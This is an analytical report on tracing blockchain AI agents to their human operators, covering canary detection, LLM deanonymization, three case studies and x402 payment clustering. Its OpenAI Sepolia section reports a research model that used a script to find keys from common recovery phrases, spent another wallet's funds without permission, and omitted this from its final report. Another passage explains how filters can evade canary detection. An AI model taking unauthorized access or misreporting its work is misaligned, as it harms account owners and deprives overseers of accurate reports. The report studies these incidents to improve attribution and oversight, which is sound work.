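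The current version adds a harder test, using a filter that has the full list of properties and is designed to change each one it detects into another. Against this filter, the search found 92% of marked conversations with nine planted properties when it required two matches, but only 47% when it required four. In the break-in exercises, with seven properties planted and five matches required, it found every marked session without a filter, 96.9% after paraphrasing and 84.4% against the new filter. It also flagged 3.8% of unmarked sessions. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the detector's setting after seeing how the options performed, so it might perform worse in a new test.

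A false-match rate of 3.8% is a serious problem at a busy vendor. If 10,000 sessions besides the one the investigator wants were active in the window, about 380 would match by accident. The protocol therefore returns a ranked list for people to review and does not claim to identify a culprit. Repeating the procedure with a new combination would remove many of the accidental matches, but agents that do similar work would tend to match again.

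The operator can escape without knowing which properties the investigator picked. The investigator plants seven properties and requires five, so the filter needs to remove only three of the seven. If the list has 28 properties and a perfect filter removes 14 of them from everything the agent reads, the paper's formula gives the operator an 81% chance of escaping. Removing seven gives a 22% chance, and the operator is certain to escape only if the filter removes 24. The filters in the tests were far from perfect, which is why even the informed one usually failed.

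Chocron and colleagues argue that heavy filtering would also ruin the agent's work, because the properties are part of the information it needs. The evidence for this is mixed. A filter that searched for planted strings cut the share of break-in exercises the agent solved from 51% to 9%. The effect is hard to see with semantic canaries, because planting them without a filter produced solve rates ranging from 21% to 50%, compared with 46% on unaltered sites.

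The amount of work for the vendor depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of its whole archive. In trials with up to 13,000 sessions, the time needed to find a string rose in proportion to the number of sessions. To find a semantic canary, the vendor must run a small classifier on every session in the window and keep the classifier's inputs for a while. Investigators have to make their request before the vendor deletes those inputs.

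The protocol works only if the right vendor agrees to search. An operator can also avoid it by running an open model on its own hardware, which Chocron and colleagues treat as outside their scope. They argue that even capable attackers rent models, and cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. The report is good evidence about espionage, which benefits from the strongest models, but weaker evidence about wallet agents, because a model that fits on a home computer may be good enough for routine payments.

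### Linking wallets to social media accounts

Investigators can also look for the operator in public posts, and language models have made this much cheaper. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous accounts to people by what those people had written, but tested no wallets. Protos, in *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media*, reported that an attempt cost less than $4 in many cases. It described the research as an alarming development for wallet owners, though it mentioned that the researchers had not focused on wallets.

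Their first experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its answers were right. It declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

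In a larger test, a system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Software shortlisted the 100 accounts whose content was most similar to each profile, and language models then chose one and rated their confidence. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. When matching people's film discussions in different parts of Reddit, which contained less personal material, it found only 2.8% at the same precision.

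These results probably overstate how well the method would find an operator who is hiding. The Hacker News members had linked their accounts publicly, and every LinkedIn profile had a true match among the candidates. If an operator has no account on the site being searched, any match the method returns is wrong. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated results for a case where only one search in 10,000 had a real match. With a strict setting, 90% of the matches returned could still be right, but the method would find only about 9% of the people who could be found. They warn that estimates for such rare matches vary a great deal.

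Details that people reveal about their transactions, such as a date, a token or an amount, can help link a wallet to a social account. In *Pseudonymity at Risk*, Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026) studied these details, which they call off-chain cues, by searching Ethereum's history for accounts that fitted each one. The search began with 216,376,711 accounts, so a cue that leaves *k* candidates supplies log₂(216,376,711 / *k*) bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and about 27.7 bits single out one account.

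The day of a transaction supplied 9.8 bits of information on average. The exact amount supplied 24.7 bits and singled out one account in 70% of trials. The first and last four characters of an address, which people often leave visible in screenshots, singled out one account in 99.8% of trials. Weak cues can also narrow the search when combined. The day an account was first active and one common token it had used together supplied 17.9 bits, which leaves around 900 candidates.

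Smirnov and colleagues also simulated using a real disclosure to identify depositors. In 2022, bankruptcy filings for the cryptocurrency platform Celsius revealed customers' names with the dates, tokens and exact amounts of their transactions, but without their blockchain addresses. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not use the names and worked from public transfers into 11 known Celsius addresses. The day, token and amount together singled out about 85.7% of depositors. Anyone with the filings could have matched names to many of those accounts without a subpoena.

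To find out how often people volunteer such details, the researchers had a Google model read 10,000 tweets about cryptocurrencies from 2020 and early 2021. It found at least one cue in 23.81% of them. A cue can be as slight as the name of a token the writer owns, so this figure is not the share of tweets that anyone could trace to a wallet.

Agents would probably be harder to link than the people in these studies. An agent's posts follow its instructions and may contain nothing about the operator's life, and Lermen and colleagues filtered bots out of their main Reddit data. Smirnov and colleagues assume that each person has one address, while an operator may have hundreds. They found that ten known dates of activity identified an account in 59% of cases, but they excluded accounts with more than 250 transactions in the year, which a busy agent would easily exceed. Exact amounts are also less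 useful when thousands of agents pay the same tenth of a cent. The operator's own posts are more useful than the agent's. A developer who mentions putting 413.27 USDC into a new agent last Tuesday may give an investigator enough to find the wallet.

### The cost to people who are not the target

An investigator could combine the two methods by using transaction details to link a wallet to a pseudonymous account, then using the account's posts to link it to a name. An error at either step could produce the wrong name, and neither study tested the combination.

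The number of people wrongly named depends partly on how strict the investigator is. In the test with 89,000 accounts, the 90% setting would produce about 542 correct names and 60 false ones for every 1,000 people searched. The 99% setting would produce 451 correct names and about five false ones. Giving up 91 correct names to avoid 55 false ones seems worthwhile if the next step is to freeze someone's account or accuse them in public, though about five people would still have to answer for a wallet they had never used.

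Correctly identifying an operator can also cause harm. Anyone who knows who owns an address can read its whole transaction history, and Smirnov and colleagues list phishing, extortion and possibly physical attack among the dangers. Most operators whose agents buy data have presumably done nothing that would justify naming them. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use their method against dissidents and journalists, and they withheld their code and data to limit misuse.

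Automated searches mainly save investigators time. A search can reduce thousands of candidates to a few, and the records of an exchange or hosting firm can then confirm or rule out each one. Investigators still need those records because similar writing or a matching amount doesn't show who holds a key today. Legal demands also usually require somebody to give a reason for wanting the name, a safeguard that is missing when anyone with a few dollars can run a search on anyone.

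The canary protocol is easier to supervise because the search stays inside the vendor, and Chocron and colleagues want it limited to authorised requests that the vendor logs and reviews. But the vendor's staff could still read the private prompts of an innocent customer among the 380 accidental matches. Requiring a second, independent record before anyone discloses a name would protect most of these people. It would also show how often the first method identified the wrong person.

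## What do operators disclose, and can it be checked?

Some operators name themselves, so investigators don't have to find a customer record to identify them. Andy Ayrey, Nik Pash and OpenAI have all done this, and have also described how much a model decided and how much a person decided. Anyone can check part of these disclosures against the blockchain, but checking who made the decisions usually requires records that only the operator holds.

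### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on X. Its creator, Ayrey, is a performance artist and independent researcher. According to dev.ua, he says he built it on Meta's Llama model and trained it on his conversations with another model, Claude Opus. In October 2024 somebody launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin based on a mock religion in the bot's posts. A memecoin is a token that people trade mainly because of a joke. The bot promoted GOAT, and on 12 October the account posted the address of a wallet on Solana, a public blockchain separate from Ethereum.

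Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) recorded that users quickly sent that address more than 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000. Later that month, the wallet held roughly $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens, according to the crypto news site Unchained. These balances are weak evidence of anyone's decisions, because people can send tokens to an address without its holder's consent. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes the GOAT as gifts, and Arkham suspected that some people sent other memecoins as marketing. The headlines about the first AI millionaire described the balance accurately, but the Daily Dot pointed out at the time that the money came from traders' donations.

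On 20 October the account misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and many followers concluded that a person was writing the posts. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported that GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. The typo was poor evidence of a human author, because language models learn from text full of misspellings and can reproduce them. Ayrey also said the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read posts on X.

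During the sell-off, Ayrey disclosed that he controlled the bot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. He said he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, and had never traded it. He said the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he put no messages into its prompts. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* adds that his own tokens were gifts, and that he promised to leave the wallet's holdings alone until it had transparent governance.

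That promise was the easiest of these statements to check, because anyone could see a transfer out of the published address. If Ayrey had also named the address that held his own tokens, anyone could have confirmed its balance and that he had sold nothing from it, but not that he had no other addresses. Outsiders could not check what he said about the posts.

Later that month the account posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet." Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, asked the bot whether its existing wallet was "fully controlled by your (human) creator" and offered to help set up one it could control. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and a memecoin of that name rose in price. Armstrong repeated his offer.

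Armstrong put his question to the bot, but its answer would not have been evidence of who controlled the wallet, and Ayrey had already said that he did. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, quotes Ayrey as saying that Truth Terminal has claimed to be sentient, a forest, a god and, sometimes, Ayrey. A new wallet from Coinbase wouldn't have settled the matter either, because whoever could log in to it, or shut down the bot, would still have had control.

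Ayrey's statement that the model writes its own posts can be true even if a person makes many of the choices about what it posts. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explains that he selects branches of the model's output, finds the salient parts and generates more text from them. He also reportedly approved posts before they appeared. If a person picks one of eight continuations at each of five points, he is choosing among 32,768 possible posts, all written entirely by the model. Arkham nevertheless described the bot as able to "freely tweet autonomously".

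The bot depended on Ayrey even more for anything other than text. He told the Collective Intelligence Project that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. He credited it with creating a website and helping to register a domain name, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reported that the registration had needed his two-factor login and that a person had to fix a fault with the domain. According to IQ.wiki, the bot could produce only text and memes and could not trade. If so, a person carried out every transaction from the wallet, even those the model had asked for.

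In early 2025, Ayrey's team created the Truth Collective, a non-profit foundation that is to manage Truth Terminal's crypto and intellectual property until AI systems can legally own things, according to dev.ua. *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human* puts the peak value of wallets linked to the bot and its creator at up to $66 million. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold the Fartcoin tokens privately on condition that they be "held responsibly". An observer could see those tokens leave the wallet but could not see the condition.

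A public register can confirm that a foundation exists and may name its directors, but it doesn't show who holds the wallet's keys. Handing over a private key means copying a number, which leaves no trace on the chain, and the previous holder can keep a copy. Moving the tokens to a new address would be visible, but outsiders would still have to take the foundation's word that Ayrey had never had the new key.

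### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde around 20 February 2026. He gave it an X account and a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, and told it to reach $1 million. Strangers soon created a memecoin named LOBSTAR and assigned the agent's wallet 5% of the supply, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

Two days later an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. At 4:32 pm UTC the wallet sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, worth about $441,788 at market price, according to HodlFM. He sold the tokens about 15 minutes later for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Anyone can confirm the transfer and the sale on-chain. The agent's account then posted that it had meant to send four dollars, but Pash had created that account and could presumably have written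 the post himself.

The best-known explanation came from Branch, an X user with no stated connection to the project. Solana stores a token amount as a whole number, and each token has a setting for where the decimal point goes. Branch suggested that the agent was trying to send 52,439 LOBSTAR, worth about 4 SOL, but that its software confused a token with six decimals and one with nine, which multiplied the amount by a thousand. The theory needs at least one correction, because Branch named USDC as the token with nine decimals. On Solana, USDC has six and SOL has nine.

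A larger problem with the decimal-error explanation is that Branch got the figure of 52,439 by dividing the actual transfer by a thousand, so the factor of a thousand is an assumption. Coin360 noted that the transfer was also the wallet's entire LOBSTAR balance. A decimal error would have emptied the wallet exactly only if the intended gift happened to be a thousandth of the balance, or if the software reduced an oversized request to the amount available.

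Pash's own explanation, which he posted on 23 February, accounts for the empty wallet better. SolanaFloor summarises it as follows:

1. The name of one of the agent's tools exceeded a character limit, and the resulting error crashed the session before the agent could save its recent memory.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent still had its identity files and long-term notes but no longer knew that it held a large allocation of LOBSTAR.
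3. Following its habit of buying tokens to give away, it bought a small amount and checked its balance.
4. It took the whole balance, about 52 million tokens, for the new purchase and sent all of it.

HodlFM embedded Pash's post but still told readers that he had given no detailed explanation, and offered Branch's theory instead.

Part of Pash's account can be checked on-chain, where a small purchase of LOBSTAR should appear just before 4:32 pm. If it is missing, that would count heavily against him, but finding it would not prove him right, because he could have made both the purchase and the transfer by hand. The crash, the lost memory and the mistaken inference are visible only in the agent's logs. Neither SolanaFloor nor HodlFM mentions any published logs, so outsiders could not use them to rule out a human-made transfer.

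Some traders suspected a stunt. The agent's wallet received fees from trading in LOBSTAR, and within 24 hours of the incident the token had traded about $42 million. By the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 despite the loss. The fees supply a motive, but HodlFM found no confirmation of the claim. An investigator could look for an accomplice by checking who funded the recipient's address and where his $40,000 went. A link to Pash would support the suspicion. Finding no link wouldn't rule out a stunt, because Pash could have sent the tokens to a real stranger himself.

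Public databases can make an operator's account look better established than it is. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, classifies the episode as a malfunction in which the agent misread a request. Software wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view, so the entry is not independent confirmation of the operator's account.

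### OpenAI's model on Sepolia

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent spent from a wallet that belonged to neither the agent nor its operator. On 26 June the company had asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy its contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers test Ethereum applications using ether with no market value. Deploying a contract there still requires a fee. OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from wallets it might find, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

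The model first tried to get free test ether from developer services and failed. It then wrote a script that used recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which software derives private keys. These phrases were widely known because developers commonly reuse them in tests. The script checked 362 addresses derived from these phrases until it found one with enough ether, and the model signed the deployment with that wallet's key.

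Someone watching Sepolia would have seen an ordinary deployment with a valid signature. Nothing in it showed the involvement of a model or OpenAI, or a lack of permission. The 362 balance checks left no trace on the chain because reading a balance takes no transaction. An analyst who used the shared-deployer rule would have attributed the contract to the wallet's owner, who had nothing to do with it. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that nobody has identified that owner.

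Almost all the information that matters for attribution came from OpenAI's logs, which recorded the company's own role, the instructions, the search and the model's reasoning before it spent the money. That reasoning addressed whether using the funds was ethical and concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" (quoted in Schenck, 2026, *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*). If the logs are complete, they are strong evidence that no employee chose the wallet.

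The model's final report on the task did not mention the unauthorised spending. OpenAI learned of it on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). An operator who relies on an agent's summary of its own work can therefore unknowingly give a false account, and raw logs help only if someone reads them.

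Outsiders can't confirm any of this on-chain, because OpenAI redacted the address, the amount and the recovery phrase. Publishing the address would let anyone match it to a well-known phrase and spend what is left, but the tokens are worthless, so the harm would be small compared with the benefit of letting people find the transaction. A determined outsider could derive addresses from common phrases and look for deployments on 26 June, but couldn't tell which deployment was OpenAI's.

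### Reasons to overstate or understate human control

GOAT's fall shows how much an operator can gain if people believe the agent is independent. A drop of nearly 60% to $0.21 implies an earlier price of about $0.52, so Ayrey's tokens lost roughly $390,000 on paper. Kelly Ye, a fund manager with money in GOAT, told Unchained that people around the project saw it as a symbol of AI development free from control by companies "or even humans". Anyone who holds such a token has a reason to play down human involvement in the posts.

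Admitting that he controlled the wallet also suited Ayrey, though it might seem to go against that interest. GOAT's holders had reason to fear a sudden sale by an unpredictable bot, and his promise to leave the wallet alone would have reassured them. His statements that a person controlled the money and that the model wrote the words may well both be true, but both suited him, so neither gains credibility as an admission against his own interest.

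Taxes can also affect what operators disclose. CryptoRank reported that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without giving Ayrey an outsized tax bill on their paper value. An operator in this position may want to say that the agent owns the money, regardless of who can spend it. Other operators may exaggerate human control. For example, a company that sells supervised agents has an incentive to make customers believe that people examine every payment.

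When something goes wrong, the operator usually benefits from saying that the agent did it, whatever the legal effect. In Pash's explanation, the transfer was a software failure, though he acknowledged an oversight that cost real money. OpenAI wrote that the case shows a model "can substitute its own judgment about likely harm" for an account holder's permission. That is a fair reading of the logs as the press has described them, but it emphasizes the model's reasoning. OpenAI had also let the model reach the live internet and missed the spending for three months.

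A company's admission of an embarrassing incident is more credible than a boast, but the company still chooses which incidents to admit. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an earlier case in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had just exposed the case by finding roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A single contract on Sepolia would not have stood out like that. OpenAI's public list of such incidents had 19 entries by mid-October, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it leaves out.

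An investigator can allow for these incentives by giving an operator's statement a likelihood ratio, as with a clustering signal. Suppose 95% of operators would blame the agent for a costly transfer if it had made the transfer, and 80% would blame it even if they had made the transfer themselves. The ratio is then only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. An investigator who started at 50% should raise the probability that the agent did it to about 54%.

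### Tests that an operator could pass or fail

Stronger evidence must be hard for a dishonest operator to produce. An on-chain registration, such as an entry under the ERC-8004 standard for agents, doesn't qualify when it only repeats what the operator typed in. The table shows better tests applied to claims from the three cases.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What could still be wrong |
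|---|---|---|
| Ayrey controls Truth Terminal's wallet | His signature on a fresh message | Someone else may also have the key |
| The foundation has taken over the wallet | A transfer to a new address, and a signature from the foundation's named signer | Ayrey may have a copy of the new key |
| The model wrote the posts | Prompts, every draft and a copy of the model | Ayrey may have withheld drafts |
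| Lost memory caused Lobstar Wilde's transfer | Logs that Pash could not have changed afterwards | A person may have typed the request |
| OpenAI's model found the key unaided | The wallet's address, and full transcripts for outside reviewers | OpenAI may have left out transcripts |

The easiest way to test whether an operator controls a wallet is to ask for a signed message. A sceptic chooses a sentence that includes the date and a random number, and the operator signs it with the wallet's key, which moves no money. The random number stops the operator from presenting an old message that someone else signed. A post from the agent's usual social account is weaker evidence because someone else may have taken over the account. According to Protos, Ayrey said that he lost access to his X account on 28 October 2024, and a hacker used it to draw $400,000 into a scam.

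The signature doesn't show that the signer is the only person with the key. On Sepolia, anyone with the wallet's recovery phrase could have signed as its owner. An operator also can't use a signature to prove that they don't have a key, since a person who has one can decline to sign.

Full prompts and logs provide more evidence about decisions. A reviewer would first compare them with the on-chain transactions. The log should contain a request from the model just before each transaction from the wallet, with the same amount and recipient. If a transaction has no such entry, somebody may have used the key without the agent. Lobstar Wilde's logs should contain the tool-name error, a new session, a balance of about 52.4 million tokens and then a request to send all of them.

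Truth Terminal's posts would allow a more exact test. With a copy of the model and its input, a reviewer could calculate the probability that the model would produce "grouops" at that point. A probability of one in a thousand would be unremarkable for a bot that writes thousands of words, while one in a trillion would suggest that a person typed it. The reviewer would also need the drafts Ayrey rejected to determine how selective he was.

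An operator can leave things out of a log or write a false one later to match the public transactions. Reviewers can struggle to get complete records even when a company cooperates. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Its reviewers worked on OpenAI's premises for a planned two days in July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time to supply a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they had noted gaps. For a smaller operator such as Pash, the model vendor's logs would be a useful check on the operator's own.

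Operators can also make their logs harder to falsify by publishing a hash of each log in a blockchain transaction. A hash is a short number computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The log can stay private until a dispute arises. Anyone can then hash the released file and confirm that it existed in exactly that form by the time of the transaction. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove an entry without breaking the sequence.

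How much this helps depends on when the software commits its log. If Lobstar Wilde's software had committed its log every hour on the hour, Pash would have had 28 minutes after the transfer to rewrite the entry, whereas committing each request before sending the payment would have left him no time. The commitments also have to come from a single address that the operator names beforehand. Otherwise, the operator could prepare several logs and later reveal the most convenient one.

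A commitment can show that the text of a log hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but not who wrote it. If a person types a payment request and the software records it as the model's output, the false entry will still have a valid hash and timestamp. To rule this out, the operator would need evidence of what the computer was running when it produced the entry, or a matching record from a vendor with no stake in the claim. Some processors can sign the first kind of evidence.

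## How many separate operators stand behind the agents counted on public blockchains?

Published figures for AI agents on blockchains usually count payments, wallet addresses or register entries, not operators. The best evidence on the number of operators comes from studies of x402 payments and the ERC-8004 agent register.

### What the x402 totals count

Ling and colleagues counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments were worth $44.1 million and went from 491,587 payer addresses to 116,781 recipients. Supporters of agent payments take totals this large as proof that agents have begun to buy and sell on their own.

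The x402 total depends heavily on how the analyst identifies a payment. Counting every signed USDC transfer of the type x402 uses gives 140.3 million transfers worth $772 million. Ling and colleagues kept only those relayed by 30 listed facilitators, which removed 2.5% of the transfers but 94% of their value. A dollar figure for x402 quoted without its counting rule could therefore be off by a factor of 17.

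Operators can also inflate the number of payments at almost no cost. An operator that pays itself gets its money back, and Ling and colleagues estimate that repeating every payment in their data would cost the facilitators only about $355,583 in network fees. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $142,996. Some public sites rank services by completed payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate the count.

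### From 112 payer addresses to three operators

Ling and colleagues grouped the payers using the common-funder and address-ending rules described earlier. They also required that nearly all the addresses a funder funds belong to one set of payers and their hub, the address that receives most of their payments. An exchange fails this test because its customers spend their money all over the chain. The test is less likely to exclude a small wallet company whose customers all buy through the company's own hub, so those customers could be mistaken for a single operator.

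Before grouping, it takes the 112 busiest payer addresses to account for more than half of all payments. After grouping, it takes three operators:

- lnpay, with 23.08% of payments
- t54, with 21.74%
- a campaign in November 2025 in which wallets paid themselves, with 20.13%

The first two names come from the web domains the hubs advertise under. The campaign consisted almost entirely of three wallets, which the common-funder rule could not link because their first money came from two exchanges. The evidence linking them is that all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November.

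The count would still be three if those wallets had different owners. Together they made 27,089,029 payments, so the busiest must have made at least 9 million, or 6.6% of the total. That wallet, lnpay and t54 would together account for at least 51.4% of payments. The count depends more on whether lnpay and t54 are each a single operator.

Ling and colleagues could not attribute payments from about 457,400 x402 payer addresses, or 93% of the total, to any cluster. These addresses account for only 15% of payments, about 45 each. They could belong to hundreds of thousands of people or to a few operators who funded each wallet separately. The clustering rules cannot distinguish these cases, so they do not show that x402 has only three operators, or even a few dozen.

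Counting relayers by address also overstates the number of separate operators and makes the market look more competitive than it is. Of the 129 relayers counted on Base, those ranked fourth to twelfth each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments. Nine independent firms would be unlikely to have such nearly equal shares, and Ling and colleagues conclude that one company's software was spreading its work evenly over several addresses. Coinbase alone used 40 relayer addresses and handled 63.54% of all payments.

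### Whether the money leaves the cluster

Ling and colleagues then sorted every payment by whether it reached someone outside the payer's cluster.

| Class | What the chain shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and recipient are the same address, or they belong to a cluster that no money leaves | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The payer and recipient belong to the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
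| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from wallets that paid themselves. The rest came from four clusters whose payers paid only their own hub. Those hubs handled a total of $779,489 and sent none of it outside. The rule is deliberately strict, because a cluster that sends even one cent outside goes into the internal class.

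The internal class therefore includes some clusters in which almost all payments stay inside the cluster. In one, called ainalyst, four payer wallets made 8,884,277 payments inside the cluster and 1,139 outside it. The cluster's hub got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer. The cluster around t54 made 29.5 million payments, and less than 1% of them went outside.

Fictitious payments make up about a fifth of payments by count but more than half by dollar value. Measuring dollar value instead of the number of payments therefore still gives an inflated figure, because a wallet that pays itself can reuse the same dollar any number of times.

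### The lnpay cluster

The largest cluster shows both how strong this evidence can be and where it runs out. Ling and colleagues traced its money through four stages:

1. A funder put in 10,000 USDC.
2. The cluster's 337 payer wallets received starting sums of exactly 50 or 40 USDC each.
3. These wallets made 31,551,433 payments to one hub, about 93,600 per wallet, at an average of 1.3 cents. They paid no outside seller.
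4. The hub took in $415,765 and sent $408,848, or 98.34%, back to the funder.

If the original 10,000 USDC was the only money involved, it went around the loop about 42 times. The payer wallets also received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from other wallets in the same group. Tracing the money shows one pool of capital recirculating at a net cost of $6,917, whereas counting addresses would show 337 active customers.

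The simplest explanation is that one operator paid itself to raise its count. But lnpay advertises a payment gateway, and Ling and colleagues cite its product page as an example of how custodial wallet companies fund their customers' agents. The on-chain record would look much the same if customers had paid lnpay by card and the company had recorded each purchase as a transfer between wallets it managed. In that case, the 337 wallets could represent any number of customers, and those customers would be the agents' operators even though lnpay held the keys.

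The hub's accounts limit this second explanation, because a gateway that buys from outside sellers has to pay them, and no more than $6,917 of the hub's $415,765 could have gone to sellers on-chain. For it to hold, the company would have to sell its own services or pay its suppliers some other way. Its customer records and the server logs of whatever the agents bought would settle the matter.

Ling and colleagues do not claim that one party controls the cluster, and they make no claim about lnpay's intentions or its off-chain business. They argue that the payments cannot count as independent purchases under either explanation, just as nobody counts entries in a payment processor's internal ledger as sales by shops. That argument is sound for measuring trade, but it does not establish how many people were directing the agents, which is what attribution needs.

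Fictitious and internal payments together make up 84.98% of the total. That share would fall to 72.38% if every internal cluster identified only by a common funder were a set of independent parties.

This lower figure still includes t54 as a well-supported case because 70.33% of its payers made their first payment on the same day and its hub advertises under its own domain. But a platform that opened accounts for a batch of customers on one day would leave the same traces. Removing t54 as well still leaves about 51% of all payments.

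### Why independent trade can only be bounded

Ling and colleagues place the value of independent trade between $187,861 and $20,258,746. The upper figure is the $44.1 million total minus the fictitious payments. It includes the internal payments because some of them may record real purchases by a custodial company's customers. Excluding the internal payments lowers the upper figure to $12.8 million.

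The lower figure covers unattributed payments to services listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers. The other $12.6 million of unattributed payments went to addresses outside the catalogue. Some of these addresses may belong to private services with real customers, and others may be a payer's second wallet. The highest estimate is 108 times the lowest. More blockchain data would not narrow the gap much, because the missing information is who the recipients are and whether they delivered anything.

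Neither figure is a strict limit. A seller could fund a wallet through an exchange and buy from itself, and the payment would count toward the lower figure. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between two addresses does not prove they are unrelated. Their point about custodial companies also seems to apply to the four closed clusters, though including those would add less than $0.8 million to the upper figure.

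The number of active sellers in the catalogue appears to be small. Its 25,163 listings on Base contain only 811 different recipient addresses. Of these addresses, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two sellers had used templates to produce 77.48% of the listings, and together they had earned about $2,234. When Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 returned a payment request as an x402 service should.

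Changes over time also point to a few operators. Between October and December 2025, the number of active payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while average monthly payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. Most of the largest jumps and falls in the daily count coincide with a single group of wallets starting or stopping. The biggest lasting fall came on 1 January 2026, the day Coinbase began charging for each payment, although some large groups were also winding down that month.

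Solana seems to follow the same pattern, although the count there is less exact because no event marks these payments. One address provided the initial funds for 56.59% of the 227,133 payers, or about 128,500 wallets. A single recipient received 64.52% of the payments.

x402 looks different in a later study that describes no step for grouping addresses by owner. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11,641,544 payments on Base, worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyer addresses to 84,314 seller addresses in the 30 days before 3 August 2026. It describes an active market with a broad population of sellers, but the number of sellers is hard to reconcile with a catalogue that named 811 recipients in June.

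One pair of addresses may explain much of that activity. In the data of Ling and colleagues, one payer began sending payments to one recipient on 9 June, raising the daily count by an estimated 395,000. Jin and colleagues later recorded an average of 388,051 payments a day from all payers. Ling and colleagues' data end on 23 June, so they do not show whether the pair was still active in July, but anyone with the later data could check.

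### Who registers agents under ERC-8004

Each entry under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, is a token with one owner address. It can link to a registration file that describes the agent and its services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 entries on three chains by 13 May 2026, less than four months after the first registration.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
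|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Registered several at a time | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Held by the top 1% of owner addresses | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Jin and colleagues reported 386,665 entries on 26 chains in August, but their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those in the table. This is probably because they took their totals from a public registry service, while Xiong and colleagues read the registration events directly from the chains.

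Ownership was especially concentrated among agents registered on the first day on Ethereum. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 entries, all created within 7.7 hours on 29 January. One transaction registered 182 agents. At the time of Liu's snapshot, 394 addresses owned all 10,000 entries, and the top ten owned 51.4%. The true number of owners could be lower than 394, because one person can use several addresses, or higher, because a platform can hold entries for its customers.

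Ownership looks far less concentrated on BNB Smart Chain, but that is weak evidence of many independent operators. A program can register each agent from a new address, and the ownership figures would count each address as a separate owner. The descriptions in the registration files give some reason to suspect shared software, since the 98,702 agents with usable descriptions across the three chains had only 14,530 different texts, and two templates covered most of the trading agents on BNB Smart Chain. Strangers using the same product would also produce identical texts, so the templates cannot show how many people were involved.

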